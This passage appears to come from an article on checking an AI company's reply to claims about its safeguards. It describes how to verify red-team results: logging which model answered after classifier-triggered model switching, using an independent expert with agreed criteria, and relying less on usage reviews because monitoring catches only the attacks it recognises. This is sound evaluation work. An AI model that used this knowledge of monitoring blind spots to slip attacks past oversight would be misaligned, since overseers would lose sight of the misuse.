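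Both parts of Anthropic's reply can be checked, but not from a screenshot. Some of its products switch to another model when a classifier flags a request (from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, for example), so a tester has to record which model produced each answer. An expert with no stake in the outcome has to judge whether an answer gives meaningful help, using criteria that both sides accepted beforehand. The usage review is weaker evidence, because it can find only attacks that Anthropic's own monitoring recognises.
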